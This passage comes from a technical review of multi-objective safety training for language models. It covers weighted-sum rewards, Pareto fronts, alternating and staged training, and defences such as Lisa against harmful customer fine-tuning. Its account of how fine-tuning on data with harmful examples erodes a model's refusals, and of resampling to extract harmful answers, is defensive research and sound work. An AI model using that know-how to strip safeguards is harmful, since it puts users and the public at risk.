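In practice, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the weighted rewards, as in the alignment objective that *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) sets out. The exact solution that DPO starts from still applies, with the weighted reward in place of a single one, and *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives it for any number of objectives. With two, it is

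$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(1-w)\,r_C(x,y) + w\,r_S(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a capable one scored (1, 0) and a safe one scored (0, 1), and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The safe response then has probability $\sigma((2w-1)/\beta)$. These are the values for $\beta = 0.1$:

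| Weight on safety $w$ | Probability of the safe response |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.45 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% |

Without the penalty, the model would jump from one response to the other at $w = 0.5$. With it, each weight gives a different mix of the two responses, and a developer can get practically any mix by choosing the right weight. For example, $w = 0.458$ gives the safe response 30% of the time.

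However, most of the change happens in a narrow band of weights. Moving the probability from 10% to 90% takes a change in $w$ of $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the band runs from 0.39 to 0.61, and with $\beta = 0.01$ only from 0.489 to 0.511. A developer who tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with $\beta = 0.01$ would get only the two extremes and might wrongly conclude that the front has a dent, although every mix in between was available. With a penalty as large as $\beta = 1$, by contrast, the whole range of weights moves the probability only from 27% to 73%.

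Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with several steps. If the policy visits every situation often enough, the penalized problem is strongly convex in the occupancy measures, although it isn't convex in the policy's action probabilities. Each weight then has exactly one best policy, and varying the weights reaches the whole Pareto front.

This front uses scores after the same KL penalty has been subtracted from each. The policies can fall slightly short of the Pareto front for the raw rewards. Suppose the prompt above had a third response scored (0.4, 0.4), and the reference model gave all three responses equal probability. At $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy would give the third response 16% of the time and score about 0.48 on each objective. Choosing between the other two with equal probability would score 0.5 on each.

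### Where the convexity argument stops

The argument requires random responses, but developers can turn the randomness off by having the model always pick the most probable next token. Qiu and colleagues show that when policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal ones may not maximize the weighted sum for any weight. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports this problem in small test environments. Q-learning agents, which pick the action they rate highest, missed the dented parts of a front when trained with weighted sums. A Tchebycheff version with 11 sets of weights found several more solutions but not the whole front.

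A deterministic language model can still mix capable and safe responses across prompts. It could give the capable response to 500 of 1,000 similar prompts and the safe response to the other 500, averaging 0.5 on both capability and safety. Any dents left in the Pareto front are about the size of one or two prompts' contribution to the average.

Averages can also be the wrong measure of safety. A developer might care about tail risk, such as the average safety of the worst 5% of responses. Suppose every response from A has a safety of 0, every response from B has 1 and every response from C has 0.4. If the system uses A for half its responses and B for the rest, the worst 5% all come from A, so the mixture has a tail score of 0. C still has a tail score of 0.4, so it is Pareto-optimal again, but no weight selects it.

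Some worst-case measures leave the Pareto front without dents. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers problems in which a policy is scored by its lowest average across several possible environments. A developer could similarly define safety as the lowest average across several kinds of harmful prompt. If model A fails on weapons and model B fails on fraud, tossing a coin to choose between them raises the lowest average, so the front still bulges outward.

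A developer may also refuse to release a model that is unsafe half the time. This is reasonable, because a user who wants a harmful answer can ask again, and at even odds the chance of getting at least one in five attempts is 97%. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, which Lu and colleagues cite for the limits of weighted sums, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) say that the solutions worth finding depend on which policies the decision-maker allows. The solutions that weighted sums find are enough if random mixtures of policies are acceptable. Otherwise, the decision-maker may need the rest of the Pareto front.

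A developer who rejects the coin toss can sometimes still use a weighted sum by taking the square root of each response's reward, rather than of the average score as in the previous section. A reward of 0.4 on every response then counts for more than a coin toss between 0 and 1, so equal weights select C. This works only if C earns about 0.4 on every response. If it earns 1 on 40% of them and 0 on the rest, C is also a gamble, and taking the square root doesn't change its rewards.

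### When the network is too small

The convexity theorem covers all random policies, but a network of a given size can represent only some of them. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted sums to train neural networks for simulated robots and relies on a version of the theorem by Lu, Herman and Yu (a different Lu). The theorem may not hold for the limited set of policies that these networks can represent.

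*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small network that does create dents. The network is linear, is trained with squared error, and learns $k$ tasks, each of which is to predict a number from the same input $x$. A shared layer $W$ turns the input into $q$ numbers, and a separate head $a_i$ combines these into the prediction for task $i$, $x^\top W a_i$.

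If $q \geq k$, the network can make the best linear prediction for every task at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any choice of weights reaches it. If $q < k$, which Hu and colleagues call the under-parameterized case, the tasks compete for capacity in the shared layer.

The competition is easiest to follow with $q = 1$. Let $\hat y_i$ be the list of best linear predictions for task $i$ over the training data. The shared layer can represent only one direction, a vector $s$ of length 1, and task $i$'s score is $(\hat y_i \cdot s)^2$, the part of $\hat y_i$ that the network can reproduce. As $s$ varies, the dot products trace out an ellipsoid. Squaring them discards their signs, which folds the ellipsoid into $2^{k-1}$ overlapping surfaces. Where two surfaces cross, they can form a valley with a Pareto-optimal point at the bottom. A weighted sum can select that point only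 if a single plane matches the slopes of both surfaces there, which is impossible if the slopes differ. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement.

For example, take three tasks whose $\hat y_i$ have length 1 and a dot product of $-0.2$ with each other. One choice of $s$ gives all three tasks a score of 0.36, and no other choice is better for one task without being worse for another. With equal weights, however, uneven solutions such as (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) or (0, 0.6, 0.6) have a higher sum, 1.2 compared with 1.08 for the balanced solution. Unequal weights don't select the balanced solution either. Choosing at random among the three solutions that give one task 0.8 and the others 0.2 would give each task 0.4 on average, so mixing beats the balanced solution, just as it beats C.

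Hu and colleagues found exact conditions for avoiding such valleys in two cases. For $q = 1$, condition C1 is that the signs of some of the $\hat y_i$ can be reversed so that no two have a negative dot product. This is impossible in the example, because at least one of the three pairs always has a negative dot product. For $q = k-1$, condition C2 is that a similar reversal of signs can leave the inverse of the table of dot products with no negative entries. Each condition is sufficient for weighted sums to reach the whole front. Each is also necessary under two technical assumptions, which can be dropped when there are three tasks.

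With two tasks, both conditions always hold, because reversing one sign makes a negative dot product positive. So in this model, a developer with one capability objective and one safety objective would never encounter a dent. C1 quickly becomes rare as the number of tasks grows. If the $\hat y_i$ are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, its probability shrinks as $2^{-O(k^2)}$.

Hu and colleagues used SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot's arms from their positions, velocities and accelerations. They chose three of its seven tasks, which together violate C1, and set $q = 1$. They trained with 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions clustered at the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the network does well on only one or two tasks, and left much of the centre empty. Two versions of MGDA, a Pareto gradient method, each found a balanced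 solution in the centre. This is good evidence that real data can produce dents in the front, but the researchers had deliberately made the network too small.

The proposed remedy is to keep two networks and choose between them at random for each input. The average loss is then a weighted average of the two networks' losses, which makes the set of attainable losses convex again.

These results are hard to apply to language models. Hu and colleagues' tasks have separate outputs and compete only for network capacity, so a wide enough network removes the conflict. In safety training, both rewards apply to the same response, and a conflict between them can persist in a network of any size. A language model also outputs probabilities, so a single network can learn to choose randomly between two responses, though no theorem guarantees that a particular model can represent every useful mixture.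 Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their methods extend to nonlinear networks.

### Hard to optimize, or impossible to select?

Lu and colleagues give a different reason to expect dents. They argue that random responses from a policy with many parameters make the objectives highly non-convex functions of those parameters, so that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the shape of the front depends on which pairs of scores are attainable, not on how the parameters produce them. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses the safe response above with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. Its safety score is $\sigma(\theta)$ and its capability score is $1 - \sigma(\theta)$. Neither is a convex or concave function of $\theta$, yet the attainable pairs of scores form a straight line. Randomness makes the attainable set convex, though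 Lu and colleagues count it as part of the problem. The surveys they cite, Roijers and colleagues' and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), deal with decision problems in general and don't measure the front of a language model.

Non-convexity in the parameters makes training harder, since gradient steps may stop at a model far below the front. That may explain why Lu and colleagues sometimes got better accuracy, brevity and clarity all at once by changing the weights during training than by keeping them fixed. In those cases the fixed-weight run had failed to maximize its weighted sum, because a model that is better on every objective also has a higher weighted sum. If the cause were a dent in the front, the model found by changing the weights would be better on some objectives and worse on others, and for every choice of fixed weights some other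 model would have a higher weighted sum.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes one way training can go wrong even when the Pareto front has no dent. A small KL-penalized step on the weighted reward raises an objective only if that objective's reward has a positive covariance with the weighted reward, measured over the model's current responses. Suppose a model gives a response with (capability, safety) scores of (0.6, 0) half the time, one with (0, 0.8) 49% of the time, and one with (1, 1) 1% of the time. The rare response is best on both objectives, so they don't conflict on the front. But with equal weights, the covariance for capability is about $-0.01$, so the first steps make the model less capable. If a developer stopped training there, the result would look like a trade-off.

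### Looking for a dent in real models

To demonstrate a dent in the Pareto front that matters, an experiment would need to find a model that no other model dominates and that lies below the straight line between two well-trained weighted-sum models by more than the noise in the scores. If the developer cares about average scores, choosing at random between those two models, with suitable odds, would still beat it. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have found such a model among language models trained on average rewards, and most of the failures researchers report have other explanations.

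One common failure is that a larger weight doesn't improve the objective it is meant to favour. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to produce models of business processes, with separate rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. Tripling the weight on one reward did not reliably raise that reward. Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve on the target each time. Qwen2.5 14B's process models became easier to understand but had worse syntax under all three weightings, including the one that favoured syntax.

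A dent in the front can't cause this. Let $F$ be the equally weighted sum and $J_1$ the favoured objective, so that the new training maximizes $F + 2J_1$. If the old model has the highest possible $F$ and the new one has the highest possible $F + 2J_1$, the new model's $F$ can't be higher than the old one's, so its $J_1$ must be at least as high. This holds for a front of any shape. Either the training didn't find the maximum or the test measured something other than the reward.

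*DVAO* (2026) also attributes poor fronts to training, specifically to uncontrolled scaling of the training signals, rather than to the fronts' shape. It tested accuracy weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on two Qwen models, one solving mathematics problems and the other using tools. Three fixed-weight methods gave poor fronts: one stopped improving early, one was unstable and one moved erratically as the weights changed. The paper's own method used the same range of weights but adjusted the scale of each reward's training signal according to its variance, and it found better trade-offs on both tasks.

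The narrow coverage that *ParetoHqD* attributes to weighted sums is also ambiguous, because two of the methods it compares were run at only five preferences. Five weights can easily miss a narrow range where most of the change happens.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) reports enough numbers for a rough check. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve problems accurately with few tool calls, using a method that takes weights but also includes a ranking step. These are the results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

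| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 78.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 78.7% | 1.1 |

Most of the change falls between weights of 0.2 and 0.4. A straight line from the first model to the one at 0.6 passes through 77.2% at 0.8 tool calls, and the model at 0.4 is one percentage point above that line, so the front bulges slightly outward. This evidence is weak, because rounding the tool calls to one decimal place could hide a small dent. The run with the largest weight on accuracy was less accurate than the run at 0.6 and made more tool calls, which again suggests imperfect training.

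*Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the non-convexity argument to justify Tchebycheff scalarization for improving agent harnesses, the software through which a language model uses tools and carries out tasks. It notes that the argument matters only when the objectives conflict. In its search on SecRepoBench, a secure-coding benchmark, the early generations had two harnesses that no other harness dominated, and the last generation had one that was best on both objectives. That is too few to reveal a non-convex front, which takes at least three points.

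## What happens when training alternates between the two objectives?

Alternating training works on one objective at a time and keeps switching between them, whereas a weighted sum uses both at every step. A developer can therefore use ordinary training code for each objective without combining them. If the switches are frequent, the result is close to that of a weighted sum, but if they are rare, each phase undoes much of what the previous one achieved.

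### Tossing a coin at every step

Let $L_C$ and $L_S$ be the losses for capability and safety. Before each step, the developer tosses a biased coin, so that the model takes a safety step with probability $w$ and a capability step otherwise. The average step is then

$$-\eta\,\big[(1-w)\,\nabla L_C(\theta) + w\,\nabla L_S(\theta)\big]$$

which is exactly the gradient step for the weighted loss $(1-w)L_C + wL_S$. Training on small random batches already follows the gradient only on average, and the coin toss adds one more source of noise. Fast alternation therefore aims at the same models as a weighted sum and misses the same ones, so a model in a dent of the Pareto front stays out of reach.

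A fixed schedule can replace the coin. In *Convergence rates of the stochastic alternating algorithm for bi-objective optimization*, Liu and Vicente (2022) studied a cycle of $n_C$ steps on one loss followed by $n_S$ steps on the other. They proved that if both losses are convex and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the method approaches the minimum of the weighted sum with $w = n_S/(n_C+n_S)$. After $T$ cycles, the gap to that minimum is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, or to $1/T$ if the losses are strongly convex. Ordinary gradient training on a single noisy loss has the same rates.

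They recommend alternation mainly where a weighted sum is impractical, for example when each loss has its own optimization program or their scales are hard to balance. On four small test problems, they tried all 201 ways of dividing 200 steps between the two losses, and the solutions covered the Pareto fronts about as well as those from 201 weighted sums.

Alternation and a weighted sum still differ slightly, because the first of two steps moves the model before training computes the gradient for the second. For a capability step followed by a safety step, the result is approximately

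$$\theta - \eta\,(\nabla L_C + \nabla L_S) + \eta^2 H_S \nabla L_C$$

where $H_S$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_S$, which describes how the safety gradient changes as the parameters move. The last term is negligible when $\eta$ is small, but it can add up over a long run. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) investigates this kind of interference in a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following. Joint training lagged behind training on each domain alone, and comparing the domains' gradients at a single point was not enough to diagnose the harm that successive updates did to one another. None of the four domains was safety.

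The optimizer also matters, because most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the average step no longer equals the gradient of the weighted sum. In long phases, the estimate adjusts to whichever loss is in use, so multiplying the safety loss by ten would barely change the safety steps.

### The cycle

Two losses with a single parameter are enough to show what long phases do. Let

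$$L_C = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2, \qquad L_S = \tfrac12 (x+1)^2$$

Capability is best at $x = 1$ and safety at $x = -1$, and every point between them is Pareto-optimal. With a step size of 0.1, each capability step moves $x$ a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after $K$ steps a fraction $a = 0.9^K$ of the original distance is left. Safety steps move $x$ toward $-1$ in the same way.

If the phases take turns, $K$ steps each, the model settles into a cycle in which capability phases end at some point $p$ and safety phases at $-p$. A capability phase starts at a distance of $1+p$ from its goal and ends at a distance of $1-p$. Therefore $1-p = a(1+p)$, which gives

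$$p = \frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

| Steps per phase $K$ | Ends of the cycle | $L_C$ after a capability phase | $L_S$ after a capability phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | ±0.48 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| 50 | ±0.99 | 0.00 | 1.98 |

The equal-weight compromise is $x = 0$, where both losses are 0.5. Switching objectives after every step keeps the model close to this point. With 50 steps per phase, alternation amounts to repeated staged training, and the final model depends almost entirely on which phase came last. More cycles don't help, because the model already follows nearly the same path in each one.

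Choosing the objective by coin toss gives a noisier result than alternating strictly. At $w = 0.5$ and the same step size, $x$ still averages 0, but its standard deviation is 0.23, because the same objective sometimes comes up several times in a row.

### When the cycle leaves the Pareto set

In this example the cycle is harmless in one respect: it only moves the model along the Pareto set, so wherever training stops, the model is Pareto-optimal. With more parameters that is no longer true. Add a second parameter $y$ and make capability much more sensitive to $x$ than to $y$:

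$$L_C = \tfrac12\big[9(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big], \qquad L_S = \tfrac12\big[(x+1)^2 + (y+1)^2\big]$$

The two parameters matter equally for safety. A good compromise moves $y$ toward $-1$ first, since that loses less capability for the same gain in safety. But a safety phase follows only the safety gradient, which points straight at $(-1, -1)$, so it moves $x$ as readily as $y$.

With 10 steps per phase, training cycles between (1.00, 0.48) after capability phases and (−0.30, −0.48) after safety phases. At the second point, the capability loss is 8.74 and the safety loss is 0.38. Both losses are lower at (−0.15, −0.85), where they are 7.66 and 0.37, so a developer who stopped after a safety phase would have given up capability without gaining any safety.

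Long phases will usually take a large network off the Pareto set because its losses curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. If both losses were equally curved in every direction, the Pareto set would be the straight line between their minima, and the phases would move the network back and forth along it.

### Smaller steps, shorter phases and averaged weights

The size of the swing depends mainly on the step size multiplied by the number of steps per phase. In the one-parameter example, one step of size 0.1 per phase swings the model by ±0.05, and so do ten steps of size 0.01 or 100 steps of size 0.001, the step size Liu and Vicente used in their tests. A phase with many steps can therefore cause only a small swing if the steps are small.

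Smaller steps also slow the whole run, so shortening the phases is usually the faster remedy. A developer who can't shorten them can start with large steps and shrink them toward the end. Liu and Vicente's proof relies on shrinking the steps, because the model's drift within a cycle is proportional to the step size and so disappears as the steps shrink.

Another remedy is to average the model's parameters over many steps and release the average. In the one-parameter example, the average over a full cycle is close to 0, the equal-weight compromise, even with 50 steps per phase. In the two-parameter example with 10 steps per phase, the average is about (0.58, 0). This point is far more balanced than either end of the cycle but slightly off the Pareto set, because (0.70, −0.25) has lower values of both losses.

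In practice, developers use an exponential moving average, which gives recent parameters more weight. It must cover at least a full cycle, because a shorter average follows the swings. But the old parameters in a long average make it lag behind training, as Block and Zhang (2025) note in *EMA Without the Lag*, which proposes a correction. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that averaging reduces the need to shrink the step size, since it already removes some of the noise.

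Some evidence suggests that small steps and averaging help preserve safety, though it doesn't come from alternating training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instruction data without safety data. With common settings, the model gave unsafe responses to 16% of harmful prompts. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced this to about 5%, and a moving average of the parameters reduced it to about 3%, with similar helpfulness. Here the average keeps the model close to its safe starting point, but in alternating training it would also have to cancel the swings between phases.

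Putting both objectives in every batch removes the swings caused by alternating, but not the conflict between the objectives. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on mixed batches of mathematics and chat consistently did worse than the best specialist in each domain, whether the mix was even or 9 to 1 in either direction. That alone doesn't show that the training was poor, because a Pareto-optimal compromise can also do worse than each specialist in its own domain. Training can also oscillate without alternating phases, for example when a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight that enforces a minimum safety score, overshoots.

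### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested fast alternation on language models in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. One objective was the DPO loss on human preferences from the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, so it is only partly a safety objective. The other was the SFT loss on instructions with GPT-4's responses, and it is closer to helpfulness than to capability.

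Their first method, ALRIGHT, chooses each step at random, taking a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. The second, MAXRIGHT, follows plain Tchebycheff scalarization, with weight $\lambda$ on DPO and $1-\lambda$ on SFT. Each step trains on the objective with the larger weighted gap between its current loss and its ideal loss. MAXRIGHT needs two extra training runs to find the ideal losses, one on each objective alone, but a developer can reuse the results for every $\lambda$.

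MAXRIGHT and ALRIGHT can produce different models with the same $\lambda$. In the one-parameter example above, with a weight of 0.25 on safety, a weighted sum gives $x = 0.5$, whereas balancing the weighted shortfalls gives $x = 0.27$.

Fernando and colleagues proved one theorem about staged training and one about ALRIGHT. Both concern the gap between the trained model's weighted loss, $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}$, and the lowest attainable value. They showed that for some datasets, staged training never shrinks this gap below a positive constant, however long the two stages are, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

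The proof uses a model with one parameter and these losses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

Lowering $\theta$ reduces the DPO loss but increases the SFT loss. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest at $\theta = -5$. A long DPO stage pushes $\theta$ far below that, and an equally long SFT stage pushes it back up past 0, where the combined loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. Longer stages don't help, because a longer SFT stage pushes $\theta$ even further up.

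For ALRIGHT, they proved that with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about 6.7. The proof uses the coin-toss argument that the average step is a gradient step on the weighted loss, so standard results for noisy gradient training apply.

The two theorems contrast less directly than they seem to. The result for staged training shows only that some datasets cause trouble. In Plaut's experiments with agents, safety gains persisted through later helpfulness training. The result for ALRIGHT holds for any dataset, but only for models in which both losses are convex, such as a language model whose training changes only the output layer. In their experiments, Fernando and colleagues trained small adapters inside the network, which the theorem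 doesn't cover.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

In the main experiment, Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for four passes through the data. Staged training used SFT and then DPO, with DPO taking up one, two or three of the four passes. The mixed method used both losses at every step. They tested general knowledge with MMLU. They also measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to the one human labellers had chosen in the preference data.

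| Method | MMLU, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | MMLU, 0.5 | MMLU, 0.75 | Win rate, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | Win rate, 0.5 | Win rate, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Mixed | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Staged training has a much lower average win rate (61%) than mixing (85%), ALRIGHT (87%) or MAXRIGHT (85%). The three joint methods are too close to rank, especially since the results have no error bars.

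The paper's MMLU results don't fully support its claim that alternation consistently beats the other methods. ALRIGHT scores slightly below staged training at $\lambda = 0.5$, and MAXRIGHT scores below it at $\lambda = 0.25$. Changing $\lambda$ also doesn't affect the results as it should, since ALRIGHT has its highest win rate at 0.25, the smallest weight on the preference data. In theory, ALRIGHT and mixing should lead to the same model when they use the same $\lambda$, so the differences of up to six points between them probably reflect noise and imperfect training.

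Staged training also does surprisingly badly on win rate, given that preference training came last. If a model forgets its first stage, it should lose what it learned from SFT. The win rate is probably low because it partly measures SFT. GPT-4 wrote the SFT responses, and a closely related model judged the results. In one sample response, the staged model answers a question about what goes in a tackle box with "Lures for fish. And stuff." The other models give the kind of full, organized answer that GPT-4 writes. The result therefore fits with forgetting, but the model mainly forgot a style of response rather than safety.

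The comparison also favours the joint methods because Fernando and colleagues stopped the joint runs once those runs reached a reference front, obtained by running ALRIGHT, whereas staged training had no such stopping rule.

Experiments with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, measured the losses directly and gave clearer evidence of forgetting. Staged training that ended with SFT favoured SFT, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. ALRIGHT's models were spread evenly along the Pareto front, about as widely as those from mixing. MAXRIGHT's models came closest to the ideal point.

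The practical advantage of alternation is that it takes less computation than mixing. On Llama-3-8B, mixing took up to 58% longer than staged training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as staged training. Mixing computes two gradients for every step and usually holds both computations in memory. A developer can avoid this by computing the gradients one after the other and adding them before the step. Each step still takes twice as much computation as an alternating step, though it is less noisy.

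MAXRIGHT takes extra computation because it must evaluate both objectives to compare them. To save time, Fernando and colleagues made the full comparison only every 10 steps in their main experiments. Between comparisons, the method updated the recorded shortfall only for the objective it was training on. When they compared the objectives only every 1,000 steps on Pythia-1B, the model oscillated widely and drifted away from the ideal point.

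When the objectives conflict, this rule makes the phases longer and the swings wider until the next full comparison, because each phase has to reach a lower weighted shortfall than the one before. Suppose the model trains on DPO until the weighted DPO shortfall drops below the last recorded one for SFT. The SFT shortfall has grown in the meantime, so the model must train on SFT until that shortfall drops below the value at which DPO stopped.

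### Lisa: tying each phase to the last

Alternation can also keep a model safe while somebody else trains it. Companies let customers fine-tune language models on their own data, and even a small share of harmful examples can undo safety training. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried alternating between the company's safety data and the customer's data. They first trained Llama-2-7B on safe responses. The customer's task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and 10% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful.

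After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the model responded harmfully to 51.6% of malicious prompts it had not seen before. Alternating 500 safety steps with 500 customer steps lowered this to 46.0%. The rate was 37.3% with 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps, and 48.4% with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps.

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results with few safety steps to excess drift, meaning that the model moves too far in each phase. Their measurements show drift, but the way steps are divided between the phases also changes the objective. Liu and Vicente's result implies that alternating 100 safety steps with 900 customer steps amounts to optimizing a weighted sum with only 0.1 on safety, so some of the harm would remain even without drift. Using 10 safety steps and 90 customer steps would keep that weight but shorten the phases, which would help separate the two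 effects.

Their remedy, Lisa (short for lazy safety alignment), ties each phase to the end of the previous one. If $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ are the parameters at the last switch, the next phase minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the safety loss or the customer's loss, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the tie. The added part is called a proximal term. In the one-parameter example, even an endless phase now covers only a fraction $1/(1+\rho)$ of the distance to its goal, and the cycle runs between $\pm 1/(1+2\rho)$. With $\rho = 1$ that is ±0.33, and with $\rho = 10$ it is ±0.05, as little as switching after every step.

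The tie has another effect. If each phase runs long enough to solve its problem, extra steps no longer move the model, so they no longer add weight to that phase's objective. The two phases then jointly minimize

$$L_S(\theta_1) + L_U(\theta_2) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $L_U$ is the customer's loss. This is like training two models, one safe and one useful, joined by a spring. The split should therefore matter less, and it did. Going from 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps to the reverse raised harmful responses by 11 points with plain alternation, but by less than 6 with Lisa.

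Huang and colleagues proved that Lisa converges if $\rho$ is larger than a constant that limits how fast the gradients can change. In their theorem, the sum of two gradients goes to zero, one measured at the end of a safety phase and the other at the end of a customer phase. In the one-parameter example, that sum is zero even though the model keeps moving between $\pm 1/(1+2\rho)$. The theorem therefore shows that the cycle settles, but the model may keep cycling, so the company still has to choose a point in the cycle at which to stop.

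These are the averages over five shares of harmful data, from 0 to 30%, with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps for plain alternation and Lisa:

| Method | Harmful responses | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data only | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Safety data mixed in | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Plain alternation | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Lisa, $\rho = 1$ | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| Proximal term only | 32.5% | 87.0% |

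Plain alternation with long phases did worse than mixing in safety data, and Lisa did better than both. The version in the last row uses no safety data and keeps the model close to its safe starting point throughout. It is the safest of all but much less accurate. This suggests that much of Lisa's safety comes from limiting how far the model moves, while the switches update the point it must stay close to, so that it can still learn the task.

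Lisa's benefit depends on the data. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, Lisa's model was no safer than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning (34.9% harmful responses compared with 34.6%). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Lisa cut harmful responses from 52.3% to 36.8% for Llama-2-7B but also cut accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. It improved both for Mistral-7B. Training with Lisa takes only about 8% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

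A stronger tie than the default seems to work better. On the sentiment task, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 lowered harmful responses from 40.9% to 36.3% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which uses Lisa as a baseline, also found that Lisa worked best with $\rho = 10$ and a tenth of the steps on safety data. *LSSF* (2026) compares its method with Lisa at $\rho = 1$, which may make Lisa look weaker than it is.

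*TRACE* (2026) instead alternates to train a safety patch, which is meant to restore refusals in a model after a customer has fine-tuned it. One phase simulates fine-tuning that erodes the model's safety, and the next trains the patch to repair the damage without harming performance on the task. Here the drift is useful because it exposes the patch to many differently damaged models. Ideally, the patch would be trained on all of them at once, and *TRACE* acknowledges that alternation only approximates this.

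## Does later training erase earlier safety training?

Staged training is alternating training that switches only once, and anyone who fine-tunes a safe model for a new task is in effect doing it. Fernando and colleagues proved that on some datasets staged training never gets close to the best compromise, however long the stages last, but this worst-case result doesn't show how often real models forget earlier training. In published experiments, safety has faded after one pass through harmless data but has also survived a second stage nearly intact.

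### How a model forgets

Suppose that safety training ends at parameters $\theta_S$ and that later training moves them by $\Delta$. The safety loss then changes by about

$$\nabla L_S(\theta_S) \cdot \Delta + \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H_S\, \Delta$$

where $H_S$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of $L_S$. If safety training ran to its end, the gradient $\nabla L_S$ is close to zero and most of the damage comes from the second term. That term grows with the square of the distance moved, and it depends on how sharply the safety loss curves in that direction. If $L_S = \tfrac12(10x^2 + 0.1y^2)$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 5, while the same move in $y$ raises it by 0.05. Like a phase of alternating training, later training takes no account of this difference. In joint training, the safety gradient would grow as $x$ moved away from 0 and would push it back.

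A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt changes its responses to others. Take an imaginary model with two parameters. It complies with ordinary requests with probability $\sigma(u)$ and with harmful ones with probability $\sigma(u-d)$, so $u$ is a general tendency to comply and $d$ is the effect of recognizing harm. Safety training leaves it at $u = 4$ and $d = 8$. The new data contain only ordinary requests with full answers, which push $u$ up and give $d$ no gradient at all. This is what happens by the time $u$ reaches 8:

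| Type of request | Complies before | Complies after | KL divergence from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% | 99.97% | 0.016 |
| Harmful | 1.8% | 50% | 1.33 |

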